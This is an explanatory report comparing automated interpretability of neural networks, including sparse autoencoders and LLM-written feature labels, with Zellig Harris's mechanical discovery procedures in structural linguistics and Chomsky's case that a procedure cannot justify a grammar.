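# Automated Interpretability and the Critique of Mechanical Discovery Procedures in Linguistics

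## What the two efforts try to automate

Automated interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that uses language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to explain what happens inside neural networks. Training gives a neural network its abilities by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. Developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field. To study these mechanisms, researchers divide the network into small units. Language models then write a short explanation of each unit and score how well the explanation fits.

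In linguistics, a discovery procedure is a practical, mechanical method that takes a finite body of recorded speech and produces its grammar. Some American linguists of the 1940s and 1950s tried to state such procedures in full, most thoroughly Zellig Harris of the University of Pennsylvania. Harris's student Noam Chomsky had given up on the project by 1953. According to Aronoff's *English verbs in Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky's lasting innovation was to free linguists from having to show how they had reached an analysis, and to require only that a theory of language help choose between proposed grammars.

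Both efforts try to automate the work of an experienced analyst, who divides an unfamiliar system into units and states what the units do. This raises the question of what a mechanical procedure can deliver and what must justify its output. One possible answer is that the procedure justifies its own results, so that an analysis is right because the correct steps led to it. Another is that the procedure only suggests analyses, and each suggestion must be tested independently of how it was found. The comparison between the two fields is original to this report.

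In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) draw a related parallel between the study of network internals and the change in psychology in the 1960s, when researchers stopped treating behaviour purely as responses to stimuli and began studying mental representations. Their parallel is about what a science of neural networks should study, while the comparison with discovery procedures is about how someone could arrive at a description by following rules and why others should believe it.

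### Sounds, words and the trouble with meaning

According to *Charles Francis Hockett* (Gair 2006), a memoir of one of the school's leading figures, American structural linguistics flourished from the 1930s to the 1960s and did much to turn the study of language into a science. Its founding text was Leonard Bloomfield's 1933 textbook *Language*. Much of the school's work concerned Native American languages that the linguist did not speak and that often had no written tradition. The linguist therefore needed a corpus, a finite collection of utterances that speakers had produced, and a native informant, a speaker who would supply utterances and answer questions about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011), the older anthropological linguists Franz Boas and Edward Sapir asked informants how they perceived their language, whereas Bloomfield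 worked mostly from collected texts. Both approaches produced a grammar, which for these linguists meant a description of a language's units and how they combine, rather than advice on correct speech.

The smallest of those units is the phoneme, a sound that can make the difference between one word and another. *Pat* and *bat* differ only in their first sound, and English speakers hear them as two words, so *p* and *b* belong to separate phonemes. English speakers also release the *p* of *pit* with a small puff of breath and the *p* of *spit* without one. But these two kinds of *p* never occur in the same position, a pattern linguists call complementary distribution, and no pair of English words depends on the difference. Linguists therefore count them as variants of a single phoneme.

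Languages differ in which sound differences they use to distinguish words. Bloomfield found that speakers of Menomini, a Native American language, could not hear the difference between *had* and *hat*, and had translated *Swede* as if it were *sweet*. In Menomini, a slight catch in the throat before a *k* is part of the word for "yes, indeed", and a puff of breath in the same place is part of the word for "kettle", but English speakers ignore both.

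This is a large part of why the school wanted explicit methods. If childhood trains people to ignore whatever their own language ignores, then the linguist's ear is unreliable for any other language. Bloomfield thought expertise did not solve this, because a phonetician who has learned to hear many foreign distinctions will write down the ones that happen to be familiar, and that stock of distinctions is "personal and accidental". Similarly, missionaries who described newly encountered languages from the sixteenth century on knew only the terminology of Latin grammar, and they distorted what they found to fit it. A method that anyone could follow, starting from the recorded facts of one language, seemed to offer some protection against both kinds of error.

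Meaning was the harder case. In the traditional account, a morpheme is the smallest piece of a language that carries a meaning. *Walked*, for example, consists of *walk* and a second piece that marks past time. To find morphemes by that definition, a linguist has to know what the pieces mean, and Bloomfield thought linguistics had no way to establish this. The forms of the words *wolf*, *fox* and *dog* do not show how their meanings are related, which is a question for zoologists. Defining every meaning in a language scientifically would require scientific knowledge of everything in its speakers' world. In passages that Aronoff quotes, Bloomfield called the statement of meaning "the weak point in language-study" and expected it to stay weak for a very long time, yet he still assumed that every morpheme has a constant and definite meaning.

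Bloomfield's successors tried to rely less on meaning. They took the method for finding phonemes as their model because it requires the linguist to know whether *pat* and *bat* are different words, but not what either word means. The rest of the analysis uses distribution, the sum of all the environments in which an element occurs. In 1942 Harris proposed to find morphemes by a technique as rigorous as the one for phonemes. A decade later, his *Discourse Analysis* extended the approach to whole texts with a method that did not require the analyst to know what each morpheme meant.

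This reflected a general idea of science. Bernard Bloch's 1949 obituary, *Leonard Bloomfield*, praised Bloomfield for writing about language without assuming more than observation disclosed, and for refusing to use "mind" and "will" as ready-made explanations. Bloch held to the same discipline in his own research. In the mailing-list thread *discovery procedures vs. diagnostics*, the linguist Frederick Newmeyer recalls that Bloch had to get from sounds to phonemes without any other kind of information, and that one resulting analysis was "weird".

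These linguists considered meaning important, but they distrusted the analyst's intuition about it as a step in the argument. *The Work of Zellig Harris*, a survey on a website devoted to Harris, quotes a 1945 letter in which Bloomfield rejected the charge that any group of linguists neglected meaning and warned that the supposed quarrel would harm the field. The survey also presents Harris's distributional work as a study of how the form of an utterance carries information. The procedure for phonemes still cannot work unless a speaker judges whether two utterances are the same word or different ones, but it reduces human judgment to that one small, repeatable question.

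### Neurons, features and circuits

Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. A neuron is a small unit in a layer. It multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result for a given token is the neuron's activation on that token. If a neuron had high activations on the names of cities and activations near zero everywhere else, it would naturally be described as responding to cities.

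Few neurons in a network respond to only one thing. Researchers once hoped to read networks one neuron at a time, much as some neuroscientists had speculated about a "gnostic cell" that would fire only for one very specific concept, such as a person's grandmother. But they found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for one thing. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more at nearly right angles. Features in these directions interfere with each other very little as long as only a few are active at once. Each neuron then contributes to many features, which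 is why its activations look like a jumble. Sharkey and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and leave open whether it is true of networks or merely useful.

If the meaningful units are directions and not neurons, something has to find the directions. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a study of how automated explanations fail, write the encoder as

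f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

Here x is the list of activations from one layer for one token, and f is a much longer list with one entry for each feature. The encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations for every feature and adds a constant, and the function ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Usually fewer than 1% of the features end up with a value above zero, so in a dictionary of 16,384 features, fewer than 164 are active on a given token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

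x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The decoder multiplies every active feature's direction by that feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a constant. Training adjusts both parts so as to make the following quantity small, on average over a large amount of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could just copy its input, which would explain nothing. The penalty favors a dictionary in which a few well-chosen entries account for each activation.

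Feature dictionaries still reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on activations reconstructed from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Neither term of the formula measures meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the features match any particular structure in the network is a separate matter. Researchers can check the match directly only in artificial tests, where they built the structure themselves. In a real language model, someone must propose an interpretation of a feature and then validate it. To do this by hand, a person reads passages on which the feature is active and looks for what they share.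 In one example from Kim and colleagues, a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to stand for mathematics. In another, a feature that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" picks out spelling mistakes and has nothing to do with friends or addresses.

Interpretability research resembles distributional linguistics to a limited extent. Both find their units from regularities in a large record, with little or no reliance on the analyst's sense of what the units mean. Sharkey and colleagues, writing on interpretability, even cite a 1954 paper by Harris in passing for the phrase "a bag of features", their name for a view that ignores how features are arranged relative to one another. But unlike the training of a sparse autoencoder, the linguist's method for phonemes includes a speaker's judgment that two words differ.

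Features can be parts of a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) compares the search for circuits to decompiling software, or recovering a readable program from the code that a machine runs. A circuit for verb agreement might contain features that represent whether the subject is singular or plural, features that represent the position of the verb, and connections through which the subject features raise the probability of *walks* relative to *walk* when the subject is singular. To test a proposed circuit, researchers change an activation inside it and check whether the output changes as predicted.

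A circuit may not look like anything a person would have designed. A small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used a Fourier transform, a way of breaking a signal into waves, where a person would carry. Researchers understood the method only after the network had learned it. Sharkey and colleagues use this case to argue for taking networks apart without assuming human concepts in advance. Their argument is close to Bloomfield's complaint about Latin grammar.

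### Too many units to read

Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: decompose the network into components, describe what each component does, and test the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders automate the first step. People used to do the second and third, but there are now too many features to do this by hand. Kim and colleagues report that a typical dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Each feature comes with dozens of example passages. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 1,365 hours for the smaller dictionary and about 21,800 hours for the larger, which is more than ten years of full-time work for a single layer of a single model. Researchers who inspect features by hand therefore often sample around a hundred, which is 0.6% of the smaller dictionary and 0.04% of the larger. Describing neurons instead of features would also be too much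 work, since the largest models have millions of neurons.

Interpretability researchers used one language model to label each feature and another to score the label. In 1950, by contrast, a mechanical procedure was a set of written instructions that a person carried out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the structuralists' way of working from corpora was not really practical until fast computers became cheap. The linguists wanted rules that would keep the analyst's habits out of the result, whereas interpretability researchers use language models to save labour. The models also have habits that affect the result, since Kim and colleagues find that different models bring different linguistic biases to the task and often write contradictory explanations of the same feature.

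Interpretability researchers have much better access to data than Bloomfield did. They can run a network on any text as many times as they like and measure every activation exactly, whereas an informant gets tired. But an informant knows the language and can reject a wrong analysis by saying that two words are not the same. The features of a sparse autoencoder come with no correct explanation against which to check a label, and no person or machine can judge the labels with a native speaker's authority.

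## Harris's procedures for deriving a grammar from a corpus

In Harris's procedures, a linguist writes speech down as phonemes, cuts the strings of phonemes into morphemes, sorts the morphemes into classes and then relates whole sentence patterns to one another, with each step starting from the results of the one before. Harris published the methods in a different order, with sorting into classes in 1946, cutting into morphemes in 1955 and relating sentence patterns in 1957. *Methods in Structural Linguistics* came out in 1951, but Harris had completed and circulated it by 1946, according to *Foreword* (Nevin, 2002), the introduction to a collection of essays on Harris's influence.

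According to Nevin, native speakers judge whether two utterances are the same or different, which the method for phonemes requires, and whether an utterance belongs to the language. In practice, the linguist also has to make choices at every step.

### Finding where morphemes begin and end

Hayes and Clark (1970), in *Experiments on the segmentation of an artificial speech analogue*, point out that most words on a spectrogram, a picture of recorded sound, run into the next without a gap. A linguist who has written an utterance as a string of phonemes therefore still has to find the word boundaries.

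Harris's 1955 method finds them by counting. The linguist takes the first phoneme of an utterance, asks an informant for other utterances that begin with it, and counts how many different phonemes come second. The linguist then does the same for the first two phonemes, the first three, and so on to the end. A very large corpus could take the informant's place. Hayes and Clark work through Harris's example *He's clever*, which in phonemic writing is roughly *hiyzklever*:

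| Opening stretch | Number of different phonemes that can follow |
|---|---|
| h | 9 |
| hi | 14 |
| hiy (*he*) | 29 |
| hiyz (*he's*) | 29 |
| hiyzk | 11 |
| hiyzkl | 7 |

The count for each stretch is the number of different phonemes that can follow it, regardless of how often each one does. After *hiyzk*, the vowel of *He's covered* is common and the *y* sound of *He's cured* is rare, but each adds one to the total of 11. The linguist cuts after the stretches with the highest counts. In *He's clever*, the consecutive stretches *hiy* and *hiyz* both have high counts, so the linguist cuts after each and gets *hiy.z.klever*, or *he*, *'s* and *clever*.

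The method works because the choice of phonemes narrows as a word continues. Harris estimated that an English word can begin with about 29 phonemes. Between 6 and 18 can come second, depending on the first, and usually only one to three are possible from the fifth onward. When a word ends, almost any phoneme can follow, because a new word can start. Harris discussed the method with Chomsky before publishing it, and colleagues tried it on Chinese, Thai and Burmese.

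Harris also listed the procedure's mistakes. In *It disturbed me*, the counts show no boundary before the *-d* that marks past time. In *The taxi*, they put two boundaries inside *taxi*. One remedy is to count backward from the end of the utterance, finding how many different phonemes can come before each closing stretch. But the forward and backward counts can make the same mistake. In *The silo walls were up*, both put a boundary in the middle of *silo*. The forward count peaks there because *the sigh* could end at that point, and the backward count peaks there because *low walls were up* could start at that point.

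For this reason Harris treated the cuts made by counting as tentative. In a separate analysis, the linguist tests whether each piece behaves like a morpheme elsewhere in the language, and rejoins the pieces of *taxi* when they do not.

Nobody can list every English utterance that begins with *he's k-*, so a count of 11 depends partly on which continuations the informant thinks of. The linguist's earlier choice of phonemic analysis also affects the counts somewhat, and although Harris expected the peaks to stay in the same places in most cases, they sometimes move. The linguist must then decide how far a count has to rise above its neighbours to justify a cut.

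Hayes and Clark tested whether people can find words in a similar way. Listeners heard about 45 minutes of an artificial language made of four "words" played in random order without pauses. Each word was a fixed sequence of six or eight synthetic sounds. The listeners then compared recordings with pauses between the words to recordings with pauses inside them, and chose the ones that sounded more like the language. Significantly more listeners scored above chance than below it, though none came close to a perfect score. In a second experiment, listeners could do this with a language built from 16 sounds but not with either of two languages built from four. People can evidently pick up some word-like units from the order of sounds alone, without pauses or meanings. The experiments did not test whether people do this using counts like Harris's.

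### Sorting morphemes into classes

After identifying the morphemes, the linguist has to determine which sequences of them occur. Harris (1946), in *From morpheme to utterance*, does this by repeated substitution. The linguist removes one form from an utterance, leaving a frame with a gap, and puts another form in the gap. If the result also occurs in the language, the two forms belong to the same substitution class. Lin (2000), in *The transformations of transformations*, a defence of Harris's grammar, illustrates this with the frame "Where did the ... go?" Both *child* and *young boy* fill the gap, so they are in the same class.

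Harris defines the large classes by a few standard frames. Class N contains morphemes that occur before the plural *-s*, or after *the* or an adjective, such as *hotel* and *gain*. Class V contains morphemes that occur before *-ed* or *-ing*, or after a noun and *should*, such as *take* and also *gain*. The two classes correspond roughly to nouns and verbs, but their definitions do not mention things or actions.

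A sequence of morphemes can belong to the same class as a single morpheme, as *young boy* and *child* do. *Good boy* can replace *man* almost anywhere, so Harris writes

AN = N

which means that an adjective followed by a noun has the distribution of a noun. An adverb in front changes nothing, so DAN = N as well. A transitive verb followed by a noun can likewise replace an intransitive verb. The linguist uses such equations to reduce long utterances to short formulas. *The old order changeth* has the form TANV, where T is the class of *the*. Since TAN = N, this reduces to NV, which is one of the formulas for an English sentence. Lin points out that the equations also work in reverse: if AN can stand for N, then a noun phrase can consist of an adjective and a noun. The procedure's final output is a compact list of formulas for the sentences of the language.

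Harris's equations allow phrases that are not English unless the linguist adds conditions. *Young man* is English and *good boy* can replace *man*, so the equations also allow *young good boy*. Harris had to state separately when two adjectives can stand next to each other.

Some substitutions pass the test but still give a bad analysis. In *I know John was there*, a linguist can replace *know John* with *certainly* and get a good English sentence, but *know John* is not a unit in the original. Harris had to exclude such cases without first dividing the sentence into its natural parts, because that division requires a prior way of comparing the structures of utterances, which the procedure was supposed to discover.

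The linguist must choose the frames. Grouping English verbs by whether they take *-ing* gives different classes from grouping them by whether they take *un-*, as in *untie* and *undo*. Harris preferred *-ing* because the resulting classes are useful throughout the grammar. For example, sequences of other classes can replace them, which is not true of classes based on *un-*. But at this step the linguist does not yet have the rest of the grammar, and so has to guess which frame will be useful or change it later.

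The linguist must also decide how much difference between two distributions to ignore. People write poems and wire houses, but rarely wire poems or write houses, so *poem* and *house* do not occur in all the same environments. Harris still put *poem* and *house* in one class, and *write* and *wire* in another, because a single statement about nouns and verbs could then replace two statements about smaller groups. In 1957 he described the members of a class as having "rather similar" sets of neighbours. *Cloth* and *paper*, for example, both fit "The ... tore" and "Get me a ... quick", and they share many more environments with each other than either does with *diminish*. Harris set no numerical threshold for similarity. In the thread *discovery procedures vs. diagnostics*, Adam Tallman quotes, and disputes, a review in which the linguist Pieter Seuren says that linguists gave up on discovery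 procedures precisely because no two elements of a language have exactly the same distribution.

Harris relies on meaning in at least one place, although he called the analysis strictly formal. To decide what kind of verb *made* is in *made him a good husband*, he compares it with *bought* and *thought*. *She bought him a good husband* would mean the same as *She bought a good husband for him*. But *She thought him a good husband* becomes nonsense, or at least changes its meaning greatly, as *She thought a good husband for him*. On this evidence Harris classes *made* with *think*. The test requires someone to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and that is not one of the two judgments on Nevin's list.

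Harris described two ways to arrive at the equations. In the first, the linguist collects a large amount of data and sorts it by environment. In the second, the linguist proposes an equation as a working hypothesis and then looks for counterexamples. For example, the linguist might guess from *He's a peculiar fellow* that an adjective and a noun together act as a noun, then replace *peculiar* with *older* to see whether the equation also holds for that kind of adjective. Harris called the two ways "epistemologically equivalent". If so, the support for an equation comes from the evidence about which substitutions work, whether the linguist reached it by sorting or by guessing.

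### Relating one sentence pattern to another

*He met us* is a sentence, while *his meeting us* can act as a noun. Substitution classes capture this difference in structure but not the relation between the two. In 1957 Harris defined that relation through co-occurrence, the particular words that appear together in a construction.

The input is a set of constructions, each a sequence of classes. Suppose two constructions contain the same classes. If the same combinations of words fill those classes in both, then each construction is a transform of the other. *He met us* contains the triple *he*, *meet*, *we*, and so does *his meeting us*. *The foreman put the list up* contains *foreman*, *put up*, *list*, and so does *the foreman's putting the list up*. Any triple that works in the sentence also works in the phrase, and the reverse holds too. Harris therefore writes

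N₁ v V N₂ ↔ N₁'s Ving N₂

where v stands for tense or an auxiliary verb such as *will*. Simply exchanging the two nouns would fail the test, because nobody says *The list put the foreman up*.

Lin sets out the steps for finding transformations in a new language. The linguist looks for constructions that contain the same classes, collects pairs that might be transforms, and asks native speakers whether the same combinations of words are possible in both. Harris wanted general methods where possible, but allowed others that depend on features of a particular language.

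The procedures produce a grammar with two parts, a kernel and a set of transformations. The kernel is a small set of basic sentence patterns, such as those of *A tree fell*, *A rock struck a tree* and *The man is good*. Harris listed about a dozen for English. Transformations turn kernel sentences into all the others. For example, *Smiling, he gave the book back to me* combines *He smiled* with *He gave the book back to me*. The kernel is finite, but linguists can apply transformations repeatedly, so a grammar derived from a finite sample can produce an unlimited number of sentences outside it. In *Zellig Sabbatai Harris*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Watt credits Harris with being the first to suggest, as early as 1947, that linguists could generate the sentences of a language from explicit rules, as a computer program might.

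A corpus alone could not establish that two constructions accept exactly the same combinations. In a passage from *Methods in Structural Linguistics* excerpted in *Zellig Harris* (Buccellati, 2014), Harris explains that a very large corpus might contain nearly all of a language's morphemes but would still lack most of the environments in which each can occur. Even with a record of everything speakers had said over some period, a linguist could not safely predict that a morpheme would not occur in an environment where it had never appeared. Harris thought phonemes were different, because after such a record a new sound, or an old sound in a new position, would be very unlikely in the near future.

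Harris used this argument to defend approximate classes, which might predict new utterances as well as exact classes would. For the same reason, the 1957 procedure still needs an informant. If *his meeting us* is missing from a corpus, its absence may be an accident, and only a speaker can say whether the phrase is possible. But the linguist chooses which combinations to ask about, and can ask about only a small fraction of them before deciding that the two sets match.

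Harris did not think the results were unique. A linguist could choose a somewhat different kernel for English and make up for it by changing the transformations. In Harris's view, this would make little difference to the overall picture of the language.

### The dispute over what the procedures were for

On the first page of *Methods in Structural Linguistics*, Harris discusses how linguists work in practice. In the passages that Buccellati reproduces, he says that they need not follow the procedures like a laboratory schedule, finishing each step before starting the next. They take "unnumbered short cuts and intuitive or heuristic guesses" and work on many problems at once. For example, they may have worked out the variants of several phonemes before deciding how to divide certain utterances into segments.

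Harris accepted that two linguists can analyse the same material and end up with different phonemes or morphemes. The procedures allow such differences but make each linguist's choices explicit, so that if two lists of phonemes disagree, others can see where the analyses diverged. Harris also wrote that the particular methods in the book were "not essential", as long as linguists defined their elements by distribution, consistently, unambiguously and in a way that others could check. Harris was similarly modest about the 1946 article, writing that it offers no new kind of analysis and only puts on paper the substitutions that every linguist already makes.

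Other statements from the period were more ambitious. Charles Hockett wrote in 1952 of formal procedures for working "from scratch to a complete description of the pattern of a language", in a passage that Lin quotes from Chomsky. Hockett's article then describes some formal properties of an analysis into morphemes and proposes a test for which of two analyses is more efficient. Chomsky considered this a different and more modest achievement.

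Hockett had also insisted in 1942 that an analysis of sounds must not use grammatical facts, because that would make the argument circular. In the *discovery procedures vs. diagnostics* thread, Frederick Newmeyer treats this rule as the core of the approach for the strictest members of the school, who worked in a fixed order from phonemes to morphemes, then syntax and finally discourse. Kenneth Pike, another American linguist, argued that the analysis of sounds does need grammatical information, and many colleagues were scornful. But Newmeyer notes that even Pike went on to propose procedures for finding that information.

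Historians usually place Harris among the strictest advocates of discovery procedures. Their account draws on a view of science described in Bach's 1965 essay *Structural linguistics and the philosophy of science*, in which researchers collect particular facts and generalize from them by careful induction, so that a general statement is only as reliable as the inductive steps behind it. Newmeyer recommends Harris's 1946 and 1955 articles to anyone who wants to see discovery procedures carried to an extreme. On this view, the word "Methods" in the title of Harris's 1951 book fairly describes its contents.

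Nevin rejects this history, writing that Harris did not intend the methods as practical discovery procedures and that readers have often wrongly applied Chomsky's remarks about "structural" or "taxonomic" linguistics to Harris. By Nevin's account, Harris restricted the methods to distribution for a philosophical reason. A chemist can describe chemicals in ordinary language, but a linguist has no position outside language from which to describe it. Any ready-made set of categories would already assume part of what the linguist is trying to find out, so the linguist must define each element through its relations to the others. In an earlier article, *A minimalist program for linguistics* (1993), Nevin also finds a lifelong concern with meaning in Harris's writings. Nevin knew Harris personally and writes as a defender, but Harris's own remarks on short cuts support much of this case.

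Linguists were still arguing about the evidence in December 2020, when Tallman asked the mailing list whether any text clearly supported Chomsky's reading of the earlier linguists. Tallman had found none and suggested that the idea might have been "in the air" without anyone writing it down. Newmeyer replied that there was "lots" of support. Andrew Garrett then pointed, in *discovery procedures vs. diagnostics*, to a detailed critique of Chomsky's reading in the second chapter of *Grammar and information*, Ryckman's (1986) doctoral dissertation at Columbia University.

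Lin takes a position between the two sides. In the 2000 article, Lin accepts that Harris offered discovery procedures and considers them essential to understanding his work. In a later essay that Nevin summarises, Lin argues that the procedures make better sense as a theory of how children acquire a grammar, and that they were never a manual for linguists. Harris gave some grounds for this reading in 1954, when he suggested that speakers form their habits from the same distributional facts that a linguist studies.

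Part of the disagreement comes from treating two demands on a procedure as one. The first is that a linguist who follows the steps will arrive at a grammar. Harris's texts give little support to this reading, since he allowed guesses, let linguists take the steps out of order and expected different people to get different results. The second is that a linguist must show, by explicit distributional steps, that the finished grammar follows from the data. There is much better evidence that Harris wanted this. Nevin quotes the book's first page as requiring linguists, after all their short cuts, to make sure that they have validly obtained their information. In 1991 Harris still described the goal as reaching conclusions from first principles by a single method, even where others had already reached similar conclusions. Hockett's phrase "from scratch" implies a stronger demand, that the procedure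 find the grammar as well as justify it.

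## Chomsky's case against discovery procedures

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) treats the grammar of a language as a scientific theory of that language. A physicist starts from a limited number of observations, explains them with laws about things like mass and electrons, and uses the laws to predict further observations. A linguist likewise starts from a corpus, explains it with rules about phonemes and phrases, and uses the rules to predict which sentences outside the corpus speakers will accept.

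Many different grammars can fit the same corpus, and Chomsky narrows the choice with two requirements. A grammar has to meet external conditions, most obviously that native speakers accept the sentences it generates. It also has to follow a general theory of language that defines terms such as "phoneme" and "phrase" in the same way for every language. Harris had hoped to make descriptions of different languages comparable by standardizing the linguist's methods. In a passage that Bach quotes in *Structural linguistics and the philosophy of science*, Harris says that if linguists apply identical methods to every language, any differences between their descriptions must come from the languages. Chomsky relies on shared definitions instead and leaves the linguist's method open. In the sixth chapter of his book, Chomsky considers how much the general theory should help a linguist find a grammar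 for a corpus.

### Three kinds of procedure

Chomsky describes three things that a linguist might ask of the theory. Each is a practical, mechanical method, and they differ in what goes in and what comes out:

| Procedure | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery procedure | a corpus | a grammar |
| Decision procedure | a corpus and one proposed grammar | "yes" if it is the best grammar of the language, otherwise "no" |
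| Evaluation procedure | a corpus and two proposed grammars | the better of the two |

The table lists the requirements from strongest to weakest. A linguist with a discovery procedure could also judge any proposed grammar by running the procedure and checking whether it produced the same grammar. An evaluation procedure provides much less, because it only identifies the better of two grammars, which may still be a bad one.

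Chomsky thinks it unreasonable to ask for more than an evaluation procedure. He doubts that anyone can build a useful discovery procedure, and he expects linguists who try to end up with increasingly elaborate methods that leave the important questions about language unanswered. He offers this as a judgment, and says that only developing theories of each kind and comparing them could show whether it is correct. Bach, who sides with Chomsky, admits that nobody can prove a discovery procedure impossible.

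Chomsky had drawn a related distinction in his 1951 master's thesis on Hebrew, where "discovery" meant using the formal and experimental methods of linguistics to find out which sentences are grammatical, and "description" meant constructing a grammar for those sentences. He still hoped then to make the methods of discovery fully explicit. In a 1975 recollection quoted by Lin, Chomsky says that he worked on discovery procedures and a grammar of English at the same time. He soon got results he found exciting from the English grammar, especially about auxiliary verbs, and the procedures had contributed nothing to them. His Hebrew grammar had also needed abstract elements that cutting and sorting could not have produced, because they were neither classes of sounds nor sequences of such classes.

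### Listing every possible grammar

Chomsky concedes that the word "practical" in these definitions is vague, but he considers it crucial. Suppose linguists agreed to prefer the shortest grammar. They would have an evaluation procedure, because anyone can count the symbols in two grammars. They would also have a discovery procedure of a kind. Linguists write grammars with a finite set of symbols, so they could list every sequence of symbols in order of length and test each one until one qualified as a grammar. This search would certainly find the shortest grammar in a finite time.

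Nobody who worked on discovery procedures wanted one like this. Just 50 symbols can form about 98 quadrillion sequences of length ten, and a grammar of English is far longer than that. Chomsky's example also assumes that the linguist can test whether a sequence qualifies, which would mean comparing its predictions with speakers' judgments.

The example shows that the three kinds of procedure are similar in principle. If a linguist can recognize an acceptable grammar and can measure which of two is better, then an exhaustive search may find the best one. Discovery differs from evaluation mostly in the computation this search requires. Chomsky's doubts about discovery procedures are therefore partly doubts about what people could compute, and better search methods or faster machines could weaken those doubts.

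Bach looks for a stronger argument in mathematical logic. He compares a grammar to a set of axioms and rules of proof, and sentences to theorems. Logicians have shown that, for many systems, no mechanical method can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. A linguist who arrives in Pago Pago and listens to the people there, in Bach's example, has the harder task of finding the axioms from only some of the theorems, and must identify even the basic symbols. Bach concludes that expecting a mechanical procedure for this is unreasonable. But the results in logic rule out only a method that succeeds in every case. A linguist needs one that works for human languages, which may have enough in common to make the search much easier.

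### What justifies a grammar

Chomsky's most important argument is about justification, and he put it most clearly in a paper he presented in Texas in 1958. In a passage Lin quotes, he describes a common view that to justify a grammatical description, it is both necessary and sufficient to show an explicit procedure that could have produced it mechanically from the data.

Chomsky argues that a procedure can be explicit and mechanical and still give absurd results. As an example, he proposes a rule under which any sequence of three phonemes is a morpheme. Applied to *hiyzklever*, Harris's example for finding morphemes, the rule gives *hiy*, *zkl*, *eve* and a leftover *r*. Anyone can follow the rule, it applies to every language, and it never uses facts about grammar in the analysis of sounds, but it is useless. Linguists therefore have to justify a procedure by more than its being explicit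 and mechanical.

In a 1965 passage cited in Lin's article, Chomsky writes that a proposed test for dividing speech into words has no value unless it agrees with native speakers' intuitions in a large number of clear cases. Harris's practice was consistent with this. He could call the cuts inside *taxi* and *silo* wrong only because he had another way of telling what the morphemes of English are.

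The three-phoneme rule does not show whether a procedure is necessary. Someone could accept that a grammar must match speakers' intuitions and still require the linguist to derive it by explicit steps. Chomsky replies that how a linguist found a grammar is irrelevant to whether it is right. A linguist may arrive at one by "intuition, guess-work, all sorts of partial methodological hints, reliance on past experience". In a 1959 review, also quoted by Lin, he adds that a researcher who has a sudden insight into the structure of a language will surely not reject it because no procedure produced it. Harris had come close to saying this when he called sorting the data and guessing an equation "epistemologically equivalent".

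According to Bach, a reviewer under the older standard could reject a book merely because its analysis was not "based on" formal criteria or because it used psychological terms. When linguists stopped judging claims by how someone had reached them, they went back to authors they had dismissed, such as Otto Jespersen and Wilhelm von Humboldt.

The history of a grammar matters in one respect. If a linguist adjusted the rules until they fit a set of sentences, their fit with those sentences is weak evidence for the grammar, and others need to know about the adjustment to weigh that evidence. Chomsky's approach can accommodate this because he requires a grammar to make predictions about sentences outside the corpus, which linguists can test without knowing where the rules came from.

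Chomsky says in a footnote that even partly adequate discovery procedures may give a working linguist valuable hints, or may produce a small set of grammars that the linguist can then evaluate. But he objects to treating a theory of language as a manual of such procedures, or expecting the theory to supply them.

### The comparison with other sciences

Chomsky also argues that linguists were holding themselves to a standard that no other science requires. In the 1959 review, as quoted by Lin, he writes that justifying such abstract systems by mechanical derivation "has never been thought possible in any other field". Bach supports this with a story about the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who reached a wave equation by thought alone, dropped it because it disagreed with experiments, and published a weaker version that agreed with them. When physicists later discovered the spin of the electron,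 the original equation turned out to agree with the experiments completely. No procedure that worked up from the data of the time would have produced the better equation.

Lin also cites Chomsky's statement in *Syntactic Structures* that few areas of science would seriously consider a general, practical, mechanical method for choosing among theories. But Chomsky is discussing evaluation procedures there, to reassure readers that this weaker goal is still ambitious. If the lack of a precedent in other sciences counted against discovery procedures, it would also count against evaluation procedures, which Chomsky was asking linguists to develop. The comparison is good evidence that a field can be scientific without discovery procedures, but it does not show that linguists could never have them.

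Chomsky also noticed that, while nobody is born able to derive the laws of physics from observations, every child gets from a limited experience of speech to a grammar much like everyone else's. In the 1975 recollection, he calls the child an "existence proof" that this is possible. Children have more to go on than a corpus, since people speak to them in situations that help to show what the words mean. Even so, something in the child does much the same job as a discovery procedure. Chomsky concluded that the methods he had been refining were the wrong kind to explain it.

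### Levels without circularity

Hockett and other structuralists kept facts about morphemes out of the analysis of sounds, so that the definitions of phonemes and morphemes would not depend on each other. According to Bach, "mixing of levels" was for a time the cardinal sin of the field. James Sledd pointed out at a conference in 1956 that the participants were sure mixing levels was wrong, but none of them seemed to know what it meant.

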